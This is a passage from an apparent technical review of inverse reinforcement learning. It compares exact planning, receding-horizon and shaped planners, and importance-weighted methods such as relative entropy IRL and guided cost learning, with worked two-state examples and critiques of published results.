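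$$V(s)\;\ge\;\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]}{\beta}\Big)\quad\text{for all }s.$$

Any $V$ that satisfies the inequality lies on or above the true soft value, because further sweeps can only lower it towards that value. The minimisation therefore lowers $V(s_0)$ to the soft value, which gives the min-max objective of entropy-regularised IRL. Minimising this objective on the two-state demonstrations recovers $\theta=1$. Su and Judd's program lacks this convexity because it imposes the nonlinear Bellman equation as an equality.

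None of these programs escapes the grid. They have at least one unknown per state, and most need the transitions written out in full.

### When to solve it exactly

Exact solution should be the default for problems with known transitions and up to some tens of thousands of states. It takes seconds or minutes on current hardware, and any misfit then comes from the model or the data. The case for it is strongest when the goal is to estimate the reward itself, as it was for Rust, because the nested algorithm is a maximum likelihood estimator with standard errors and tests. When the discount factor is close to 1, Newton steps are worth programming. For larger problems, the cleanest way to test a faster method is to run it on a small version of the problem and compare the result with the exact solution.

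An exact solution is exact only for the model that the learner solves. When the transitions are estimated, errors in them change the fixed point and therefore the inferred reward. In the two-state example, suppose an analyst wrongly believes that each action has the opposite of its intended effect 5% of the time. Under that model, the advantage of heading for R is $0.81\,\theta$ instead of $0.9\,\theta$. If the expert's choices show an advantage of 0.9, the likelihood fit returns $\theta=1.11$ instead of 1. Solving the inner problem more precisely would not remove this 11% error.

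## Making the planner cheaper with shorter horizons and local approximations

When the state space is too large for a grid but a good model or simulator exists, a planner can still solve the inner problem approximately by using a shorter horizon or a local approximation. However, the outer loop may adjust the reward to compensate for what the planner leaves out, so the fitted reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour well and still be wrong.

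### What a short horizon does to the reward

Control engineers rarely plan a whole task at once. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans the next $K$ steps from the current state, executes the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. This avoids computing a policy for states the system never reaches.

Using such a planner inside IRL changes the reward that is learned. Suppose the only reward in a corridor is at the far end, 20 steps away, and the planner counts everything after 5 steps as zero. At the near end, every plan scores zero, so the planner doesn't favor moving forward over standing still. The expert does walk down the corridor, so the outer loop can match the demonstrations only by putting reward along the way. The result resembles a value function more than a reward, and it will mislead an agent once the layout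 changes.

A lower discount has a milder effect. In the two-state example, heading for R has an advantage of $\hat\gamma\theta$ for a planner with discount $\hat\gamma$. The expert's choices imply an advantage of 0.9, so planning with $\hat\gamma=0.5$ returns $\theta=1.8$. This reward fits the expert's choices perfectly, but an agent that later uses it to plan with the true discount heads for R with probability 0.835 instead of the expert's 0.711. Rust's short-sighted fit, which increases the estimated running costs 35-fold, is an extreme case.

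Shorter horizons can nevertheless help when demonstrations are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the value lost by a learner that fits $N$ expert state-action pairs with discount $\hat\gamma$ when the true discount is $\gamma_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

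where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ counts the policies that some candidate reward makes optimal. The first term comes from limited data and grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount and vanishes at $\gamma_0$, so the best choice can lie in between.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a discount. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$. The argument that a low discount shrinks the set of policies requires all candidate rewards to agree on the best immediate action in each state. Without that restriction, a reward that varies freely by state and action can make any deterministic policy optimal, even at a discount of zero.

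The experiments are more persuasive. On four grid tasks with a true discount of 0.99, the best planning discount was lower than 0.99 for every amount of data. Cross-validation found it reliably by fitting on 80% of the pairs at each of 20 candidate discounts and keeping the discount whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the rest. But the score is the number of states where the learner's action differs from the expert's, so these results support short horizons for imitation and don't show whether the reward is right.

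### Matching the expert a few steps at a time

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm, RHIRL, around this kind of planner. It learns a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) that depends on the state, and adds a fixed quadratic penalty on control effort. At each step of a simulated run, it does the following:

1. Sample many control sequences of length $K$ around the current plan and simulate each from the current state.
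2. Weight each sequence by the exponential of minus its cost, with a correction for where the samples came from.
3. Adjust the cost function to make the expert's next $K$ states cheaper and the weighted simulated states more expensive.
4. Execute the first control of the weighted average plan, and repeat from the new state.

The first two steps use model predictive path integral control (MPPI) as the planner. The third step applies the usual feature-matching gradient to a window of $K$ steps. RHIRL needs the expert's states but not the actions, and it needs a simulator that can restart from the current state.

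Its error bound assumes that the KL divergence between the expert's and the planner's $K$-step controls, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, is below $\varepsilon$ at every step. The distributions of states that the expert and the learner visit then differ by less than $T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Xu, Gao and Hsu contrast this linear growth in $T$ with the quadratic growth for behavioural cloning.

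That comparison is misleading because the quadratic rate is for total cost and RHIRL's is for the distribution of states. A cloned policy's state distribution also drifts only linearly with $T$, and summing costs over $T$ steps would multiply RHIRL's bound by $T$ as well. Total variation never exceeds 1, so for a 1,000-step task the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2\times10^{-6}$.

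The case for RHIRL therefore rests on its experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 1,000-step tasks, the expert scored about 3,220:

| Planning horizon $K$ | Final score | Environment steps to pass 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | never |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

On most tasks without control noise, RHIRL performed about as well as f-IRL, which matches state distributions over the whole task. With strong noise, RHIRL reached 96% of the expert's return on Hopper, compared with 43% for f-IRL. But RHIRL also models the noise explicitly, so the shorter horizon may not explain the difference. The paper warns that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the optimiser, as happens in the corridor.

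### Planning carefully nearby and cheaply further on

The corridor problem goes away if the planner estimates the value of the state at the end of its horizon instead of setting that value to zero. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, did this for route finding on a graph of 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. They trained on 110 million routes.

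Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), first runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast graph search, to find the value of the best path from every segment to the destination. Starting from those values, it makes $H$ sweeps of the soft Bellman equation. The resulting policy is random for $H$ steps and then follows the single best path. Different values of $H$ give several older methods, which Barnes and colleagues compared in nine metropolitan areas using the same type of reward model:

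| Random steps $H$ | Equivalent method | Driving routes matched exactly | Two-wheeler routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | maximum margin planning | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| 10 | RHIP at its best | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| unlimited | maximum entropy IRL | 50.1% | 54.9% |

With $H=10$, training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Starting the soft sweeps from Dijkstra's values but running them to convergence saved only 16%. Compressing the graph, mainly by merging each segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

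RHIP's headline gains, 15.9% for driving worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers, are relative to the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties. For driving, it matched 50% of routes instead of 43%. Against the next-best IRL method, the gains were 0.4% and 0.2%, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. The finite horizon mostly improved speed, while the reward model had a much larger effect on accuracy. Switching from a linear reward to the largest model raised RHIP's driving matches from 45.5% to 50.3%.

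A finite $H$ also avoids a numerical failure. Without discounting, maximum entropy IRL sums over all paths, including endless loops, and this sum can diverge. If there are two ways to continue at every step and each step costs $c$, the paths of length $n$ contribute $2^ne^{-cn}$, and the sum is finite only if $c>\log 2\approx0.69$. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss when learned costs came close to zero.

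It is less clear whether the learned rewards are preferences. The largest model has 360 million parameters, most of them rewards for individual road segments, and some of these correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, a large positive reward offset the penalty on a gated road that the map wrongly marked as private. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, cautions that routes a platform selected need not reveal the population's preferences. The review also notes that the evaluation is proprietary.

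A continuous system has no graph for Dijkstra's algorithm to search, but a learned value function can replace the search. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) combines MPPI with a reward from a classifier that separates the expert's transitions from the learner's. In simulation, the planner planned at most 3 metres ahead on tasks up to 15 times longer. On a small real car, with one demonstration, the method deviated from the expert's path by an average of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.56 metres for GAIL's policy and 0.37 metres for an MPPI planner using GAIL's reward. The method needed fewer than half as many interactions as GAIL on the simulated task, but it hardly saved time. With a 10-step horizon, it ran 10% faster or 10% slower, depending on how many iterations the planner made per step.

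### Shaping the reward to reduce planning depth

Potential shaping offers another route to a shorter horizon, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can bring distant consequences into the immediate reward. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, use the form $r_\Phi=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, where the potential has the opposite sign from the earlier definition. They propose

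$$\Phi(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_a Q^{\text{rand}}(s,a)+V^*(s)\Big),$$

where $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is the Q-function of a policy that acts at random and $V^*$ is the optimal value without an entropy bonus. In the two-state example, the original reward gives both actions the same immediate payoff. After shaping, the action that leads to R pays 0.20 and the other pays $-0.70$, so one step of planning is enough.

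The formula comes from a bound on planning depth that contains the logarithm of $(Q^{\text{rand}}-\Phi)(V^*-\Phi)$. The midpoint of $Q^{\text{rand}}$ and $V^*$ minimises this product, but the product is negative there unless the two are equal, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The formula is therefore better read as a heuristic than as the minimiser of the bound.

Cooke and colleagues tested reward shaping on a 5×5 grid with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over 500 runs, DQN learned faster from the shaped reward than from the original. DQN failed on a reward from maximum entropy IRL that had the same optimal policy, so a reward can be correct and still be hard to optimise. They say they have not made IRL faster. They computed $V^*$ by solving the task first, which is the work that shaping is supposed to save. They hope a future algorithm could update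 the potential from running estimates.

Such an algorithm would be closely related to the methods above. Over $K$ steps, the shaping terms telescope to $\gamma^K\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the planner cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$. Planning $K$ steps with the shaped reward is therefore the same as planning with the original reward and valuing the final state at $\Phi(s_K)$. For value iteration, shaping is equivalent to a warm start from $\Phi$.

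### A quadratic around each demonstration

It is also possible to fit a reward without planning at all. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, consider deterministic tasks with continuous actions and a fixed number of steps. If $R(u)$ is the total reward of an action sequence $u$, the maximum entropy model gives the demonstrated sequence the probability density

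$$\frac{e^{R(u)}}{\int e^{R(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

The integral covers every possible action sequence, and computing it is the inner problem in another form. Levine and Koltun replace $R$ by its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $B$. The integral is then Gaussian, and the log-likelihood becomes

$$\tfrac12\,g^\top B^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log\det(-B)-\tfrac d2\log2\pi,$$

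where $d$ is the number of action variables in the whole sequence. Near a peak, $B$ is negative definite, so the first term penalises any slope at the demonstration. The second term favours rewards that fall away steeply on all sides. With a single action and reward $-\theta u^2/2$, the approximation is exact, and demonstrations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 give $\theta=4$.

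Each evaluation requires solving a linear system, which takes time cubic in the path length, or linear if the method also linearises the dynamics. On a simulated robot arm, a grid-based version of maximum entropy IRL became infeasible beyond two joints, while the local method's running time grew slowly with the number of joints.

The expert only needs to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve the demonstration. For example, a driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. Suppose the route's total reward is 2 lower than an alternative's, and reward falls off in the same way around both routes. The exact model gives the driver's route a probability of only 12%, so fitting it to repeated demonstrations lowers the alternative's reward. The local likelihood does not include the alternative. In a navigation test with locally optimal examples,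 maximum entropy IRL did not converge to the right policy however many examples it had, but the local method did.

If the expert chose the best route overall, the local method does not use that information. It also fails when a demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward guess, because the log-determinant may be undefined there. Levine and Koltun add a temporary term that turns every demonstration into a peak, then gradually remove it. The method works poorly with discontinuous features and does not cover random dynamics. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) also assumes known deterministic dynamics, but it samples whole trajectories using noisy gradient steps instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution.

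### Differentiable planners

Recent work in robotics runs the planner in full and makes the outer gradient cheap. A converged plan $w$ satisfies a set of optimality conditions $F(w,\theta)=0$, where $\theta$ now stands for the cost weights. Differentiating them gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta},$$

so the gradient takes one linear solve, however many iterations the planner needed. Rust's derivative of the value function follows from the same argument. The outer loop then reduces the squared difference between planned and demonstrated controls. As *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) points out, the formula requires an invertible $\partial F/\partial w$, and it describes the plan only locally. Doubling every cost weight also leaves a deterministic plan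 unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale.

*TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to recover 18 cost weights from 100 demonstrations of a simulated humanoid keeping its balance. Of 20 runs from random starting points, 19 ended within 1.0 of the true weights, and the median distance was 0.59. The demonstrations came from the same kind of planner with the same simplified dynamics, so the experiment tests the optimiser more than the method's ability to explain human behaviour.

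Their solver runs on a graphics processor. On a reinforcement learning benchmark at a loose tolerance, it was up to 15 times faster than the best conventional solver and 58 times faster than an earlier graphics-processor solver. At the tighter tolerance used for accurate gradients, it computed gradients about twice as fast as the conventional solver for the largest batch under the tighter control limits. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) trains a network to set the cost weights to suit the context by passing an imitation loss back through a similar planner.

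Sometimes a method can solve the planning problem once and reuse the result for every hypothesis. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reuses a single driving policy, which takes less than a day to train, to infer what drivers fail to notice. This is harder when the reward is unknown, because the policy has to change with the reward.

### Comparing the errors

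Each shortcut distorts the fitted reward in its own way:

| Shortcut | What the planner leaves out | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero value after $K$ steps | distant goals | reward spreads along the expert's path |
| Lower discount | part of the weight on later rewards | delayed rewards come out too large |
| Estimated value after $K$ steps | nothing, if the estimate is right | errors in the estimate pass into the reward |
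| Best path after $H$ steps | the number of other good routes | costs shift where that number differs |
| Quadratic around demonstrations | everything far from them | rewards elsewhere depend on how the features extrapolate |
| Differentiable local planner | better plans elsewhere | the reward may suit only the optimum that the planner finds |

Using the best path may be correct. Suppose drivers split evenly between two turns, one leading to a single good route and the other to two equally good ones. Under the maximum entropy model, more drivers take a turn that leads to more routes, so an even split implies that each of the two routes costs $\log2\approx0.69$ more than the single one. If RHIP's horizon ends before the two routes separate, it infers equal costs. Which answer is right depends on whether drivers favour a turn because it leaves more options open. Barnes and colleagues suggest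 that people weigh all paths nearby and approximate beyond that, which would explain why $H=10$ matched slightly more routes than the full computation.

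## Reweighting stored trajectories instead of solving for a policy

Even a fast planner has to run again after every reward update. Relative entropy IRL avoids this by collecting one pool of trajectories before fitting begins. For each new reward, it estimates feature expectations by giving more weight to the stored trajectories that score well under that reward. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) introduced the method for systems without a reliable model. The user needs only complete runs from a simulator or a robot, and solves for a policy once, after fitting the reward.

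### From a baseline policy to importance weights

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory of $T$ steps, $\phi(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)$ its discounted feature totals, and $\hat\phi$ the average of those totals over the demonstrations. Choose a baseline policy, for example one that acts uniformly at random, and let $P_0(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces $\tau$. The method looks for the trajectory distribution closest to $P_0$ whose feature averages roughly match the expert's:

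$$\min_P\;\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi_i(\tau)-\hat\phi_i\Big|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

The objective is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the two distributions. Boularias and colleagues derive the tolerances $\varepsilon_i$ from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much a sample average is likely to differ from its expectation. These tolerances are wide; with 10 demonstrations and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon_i$ is 39% of the feature total's full range.

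Give each feature constraint a multiplier $\theta_i$ and set the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero. The solution is an exponential reweighting of the baseline,

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{P_0(\tau)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_0(\tau)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(\tau)},$$

so the multipliers are the reward weights. They maximise the concave function $\theta^\top\hat\phi-\log Z(\theta)-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|\theta_i|$, whose slope in $\theta_i$ is

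$$\hat\phi_i-\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\phi_i(\tau)-\varepsilon_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i).$$

This is the usual feature-matching gradient with a penalty that sets a feature's weight to zero if the baseline already matches the expert on it within the tolerance.

The sum over all trajectories still involves the unknown dynamics. Suppose the pool comes from a sampling policy, which may differ from the baseline. Each trajectory's probability is then $D(\tau)\,q(\tau)$, where $D$ multiplies the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions, and $q$ multiplies the sampling policy's action probabilities. Under the baseline it is $D(\tau)\,\pi_0(\tau)$. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by dividing one probability by the other, and $D(\tau)$ cancels:

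$$\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\phi_i(\tau)\approx\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\pi_0(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(\tau_j)}.$$

The algorithm is short:

1. Run the sampling policy $N$ times, and store each trajectory's feature totals and the ratio $\pi_0/q$.
2. Average the expert's feature totals and set the tolerances.
3. Compute the weights $w_j$ for the current $\theta$ and the weighted feature averages.
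4. Take a step along the estimated gradient and return to step 3.

Each update takes on the order of $Nk$ multiplications for $N$ stored trajectories with $k$ features, and requires no interaction with the environment. With 10,000 trajectories and 290 features, that is only about 3 million multiplications.

The cancellation does not correct how the model treats chance. $P_\theta$ ranges over all trajectory distributions, including ones that no policy could produce, so the method is optimistic in the same way as the older maximum entropy model. For example, suppose the expert chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that wins or loses 3 with equal probability. Under a uniform baseline, the gamble gets a weight of $(e^3+e^{-3})/2\approx10.1$ and the safe option gets $e\approx2.7$, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 79% of the time. A soft-optimal agent at temperature 1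 would compare the expected rewards, 0 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option, and gamble 27% of the time.

Discounting causes another mismatch because the exponent discounts later rewards, while the relative entropy counts later randomness in full. The model returns a reward of about 2.0 in R instead of 1 when it is fitted with no tolerance to long demonstrations from the two-state expert. Undiscounted features avoid this mismatch in tasks of fixed length.

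### The original experiments

Boularias and colleagues ran three tests with 10 demonstrations each. In the first two, they judged each learned reward by solving for its optimal policy with the true dynamics, so that errors in policy learning would not affect the comparison.

The first was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, in which acceleration succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The reward had three features: crossing the finish line, leaving the track, and a constant. With a uniform sampling policy, relative entropy IRL learned a reward close to the true one. Maximum entropy IRL also did so using a transition model estimated from the same kind of samples, but it had the advantage of being given the possible next states. A version of maximum margin planning that ran a reinforcement learning algorithm after every reward update did worse with the same number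 of trajectories.

The second test used a 50×50 grid with random penalties, a goal in one corner and random starts. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the true one from only 10 random trajectories of 100 steps, while the model-based method failed to learn that the goal was valuable. But 10 such trajectories visit at most about 1,000 of the 2,500 cells. If a feature never appears in the pool, its weighted average is zero whatever $\theta$ is, so its reward keeps rising as long as the expert's average exceeds the tolerance. A goal missing from the pool would therefore get a reward with the right sign, but the data would not determine its size.

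The third task was the children's game of ball-in-a-cup, which has continuous states and actions, with demonstrations from motion capture. The reward had 290 features, covering 29 quantities in each of 10 time windows. One quantity was whether the ball was in the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, a local policy search using the learned reward succeeded every time. The search started from slightly perturbed human movements that just missed, so the result is weak evidence about learning the game from scratch.

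### Why the weights collapse

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that sampling avoids learning the dynamics but needs many trajectories. In the two-state example, the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Use undiscounted features and give each arrival in R a reward of 0.9. The reweighted distribution then heads for R with probability 0.711 at every step, exactly like the expert. Under a uniform baseline, each move to R multiplies a trajectory's normalised weight by $0.711/0.5=1.42$, and each move to L multiplies it by $0.289/0.5=0.58$. The average squared factor, or second moment, is

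$$\tfrac12(1.42^2+0.58^2)\approx1.178$$

per step, and therefore $1.178^T$ over $T$ steps. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how this second moment determines the effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give the same precision. For a large pool, the effective share is one divided by the second moment. It is about 19% at 10 steps and about 1 in 3,600 at 50.

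The second moment can overstate the problem, because a few rare, enormous weights dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. One of their examples, a pair of binomial distributions, is the two-state problem in another form:

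| Steps | Second moment of the weights | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 99 |
| 100 | 13 million | 9,700 |

The rule is only approximate. At 50 steps, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2.9 under the target distribution, so one standard deviation is a factor of 18 above or below 99. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ never exceeds the second moment and can be finite when the second moment is infinite. When planning data collection, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of trajectories at which estimates start to become usable, and the second moment is a more cautious target. Both grow exponentially with $T$.

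A pool that is too small can also leave the fit without a solution. Over 50 steps, the expert makes 35.5 moves to R on average, but a random trajectory makes 36 or more only 0.13% of the time. About 88% of pools of 100 random trajectories contain none that reach 36. Reweighting cannot raise a pool's average above its highest count, so in those pools, without a tolerance, the gradient stays positive and $\theta$ grows without limit.

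### Guided cost learning: moving the sampler

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives two remedies for a sample that is too small: drawing more samples, or bringing the sampling distribution closer to the target. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, chose the second. Their algorithm learns a cost and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy a few times and add the trajectories to all those collected so far.
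2. Update the cost on random batches of demonstrations and stored trajectories, using the reweighted gradient.
3. Improve the policy under the new cost, with a limit on how far it can move in KL divergence.

Each trajectory's weight is inversely proportional to its average probability under all the policies so far, so a trajectory that any one of them is likely to produce will not get an extreme weight.

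Step 3 brings back part of the inner problem, because the algorithm needs an approximate solution to it to estimate the gradient well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the ideal sampler produces trajectories in proportion to the exponential of their reward, which is how the soft-optimal policy behaves under deterministic dynamics. The algorithm saves work by taking one policy step per round and reusing the resulting policy for the next reward, as adversarial training also does. But every round needs new runs in the environment, and the weights collapse again if the policy lags too far behind the reward.

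Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the sampled batches. Otherwise the objective often fell without limit, as it does for a two-state pool with no expert-like trajectory. Since nobody knows the probability of a demonstration under the expert's policy, they estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations. This reduced accuracy only slightly in a test on a simulated point mass with a known answer. Dropping all the weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gave the right average path but far too much variation around it, while removing the entropy bonus from the policy step gave no variation. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a later variant that samples from an equal mixture of the policy and a rough density estimate of the demonstrations, to keep expert-like actions in the samples.

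### Does reweighting need hand-specified features?

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) present a method that corrects the reward to suit a partly trained policy. They criticise relative entropy IRL for requiring trajectory-level sampling and hand-specified features. The two-state example supports their objection to trajectory-level sampling, since the collapse comes from multiplying ratios along the whole trajectory.

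The objection about features is true of the 2011 algorithm but not of reweighting in general. As in the nested procedure, a neural network's derivatives can replace the features in the gradient. Finn and colleagues made this change and compared the result with guided cost learning on a real robot arm. People guided the arm by hand to demonstrate placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup:

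| Task and cost model | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy from the fit | Guided cost learning, new policy for the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The scores are success rates for the dish task and the share of almonds in the cup for the pouring task. Relative entropy IRL used at least as many trajectories to learn the cost function as guided cost learning did. These came from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration, so the sampler was much better than a random one. Relative entropy IRL still failed with the same network that worked in guided cost learning. In simulation, adding more trajectories from the same distribution generally did not help.

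A fixed pool therefore seems to be the limiting factor when the reward is flexible. A network can assign high reward to behaviour that the pool does not contain, and the weights provide no evidence against that reward. Restricting the reward to a few well-chosen features makes this less likely, which may be why the original experiments worked with so few trajectories.

The comparison is less one-sided for someone who needs the reward itself. Guided cost learning trained its policy on the test task while the cost was still changing. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the final pouring cost, it scored 34%, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL. They conclude that on complex tasks the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

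### Recursive updates without importance weights

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) removes the weights from guided cost learning so that the cost can change after every expert observation. The loss in guided cost learning contains the logarithm of an average over samples, which does not split into one term per observation, so the paper replaces the loss with an upper bound that does. If the costs and the sampling density are bounded, this upper bound is the demonstrations' average cost minus the samples' average cost, plus a constant.

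Their update resembles a Kalman filter, which refines an estimate as measurements arrive. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the cost at the $i$th expert observation minus its gradient at a sampled one, and let $H_i$ be the same difference between second-derivative matrices. Then

$$P_i=\big[(P_{i-1}+Q)^{-1}+H_i\big]^{-1},\qquad\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-P_i\,g_i,$$

where $P_i$ is now a matrix of step sizes and $Q$ a small fixed matrix that keeps the steps from shrinking to nothing. A planner then updates the sampler for the new cost.

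The bound is a weak justification for this update, because the constant can be large and lowering the bound need not lower the loss. A better justification is that $g_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the exact gradient if the sampler is soft-optimal for the current cost. If the sampler lags behind the cost, the estimate is wrong in the same way as it was for the implementer who kept the coin-flipping policy, and the update has no weights to correct the error. The second-derivative matrix $H_i$ can also have directions of negative curvature, and $P_i$ can then turn the step uphill. For a linear cost, $H_i$ is zero, so $P_i$ grows by $Q$ at every step. $P_i$ also has one row and one column per parameter, which comes to 256 million entries for the 16,000-parameter network in guided cost learning's hardest simulated task.

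The experiments used much smaller networks and one expert trajectory per task. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the recursive method scored 0.99 on a normalised scale, and guided cost learning scored 0.92. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they scored 0.49 and $-0.23$, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 1.27. In a radar-tracking task, where the target infers the radar's objective from its movements, the recursive method had a mean reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning. These means cover all training episodes, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the final cost function.

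The recursive update makes better use of each expert observation, but its inner problem still requires a good simulator and a lot of planning. Every method in the comparison used an MPPI planner, which on HalfCheetah simulated 500 trajectories of 50 steps, or 25,000 steps, for each action.

### Checking the weights and deciding whether a fixed pool is enough

The effective sample size and the largest normalised weight are easy to compute after each reward update. Both need to be monitored throughout the fit, because a pool drawn from the baseline policy has equal weights at $\theta=0$, where both measures take their best possible values.

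A more sensitive check measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, which are the top 134 in a pool of 2,000 trajectories. A larger fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ means a heavier tail. When $\hat k$ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. Up to about 0.7, estimates remain usable if smoothed values from the fitted distribution replace the largest weights, and above 0.7 they are unreliable. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation* (2026) still uses the 0.7 threshold for samples of more than 2,000 draws. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend checking the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest, which in IRL means each feature total.

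A pool can pass all these checks and still be useless, because they can't detect trajectories missing from the pool. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar warning about judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights. It therefore helps to check that the expert's feature averages lie well inside the range found in the pool. After the fit, the user should also solve for the policy once, run it, and compare its feature averages with the reweighted ones. If the dynamics are random, a gap may also arise because the model gives too much probability to lucky outcomes.

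A fixed pool is enough when episodes are short, the reward has few features, and the sampling policy already behaves somewhat like the expert. In the two-state example, increasing the sampler's probability of heading for R from 0.5 to 0.65 raises the effective share at 50 steps from 1 in 3,600 to 44%. A cloned policy with some added randomness is therefore a much better source of trajectories than random actions. The added randomness matters because a sampler that heads for R with probability 0.99 has a second moment of 8.9 per step, which is far worse than choosing at random.

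## Updating the policy and the reward together

Guided cost learning takes one policy step per round, but it needs importance weights because its policy is not yet optimal for the current cost. A single-loop method drops the weights and alternates a small policy step with a small reward step, treating the current policy as if it were optimal for the current reward. The learner then solves the inner problem only once, gradually, over the whole run. This works if the policy stays close to optimal as the reward changes.

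### Adversarial imitation

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) arrived at this alternation by analysing the policy that IRL produces. If the reward can be any function, entropy-regularised IRL is the dual of a matching problem, which is to find the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers on the equality constraints. The nested procedure is dual ascent on this problem, and it solves a full RL problem at every step. Ho and Ermon avoid these inner solves by working on the matching problem directly.

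Exact matching is useless with finite data, because it forbids every state-action pair that the recordings happen to miss. GAIL instead measures the mismatch with a discriminator, a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the objective as

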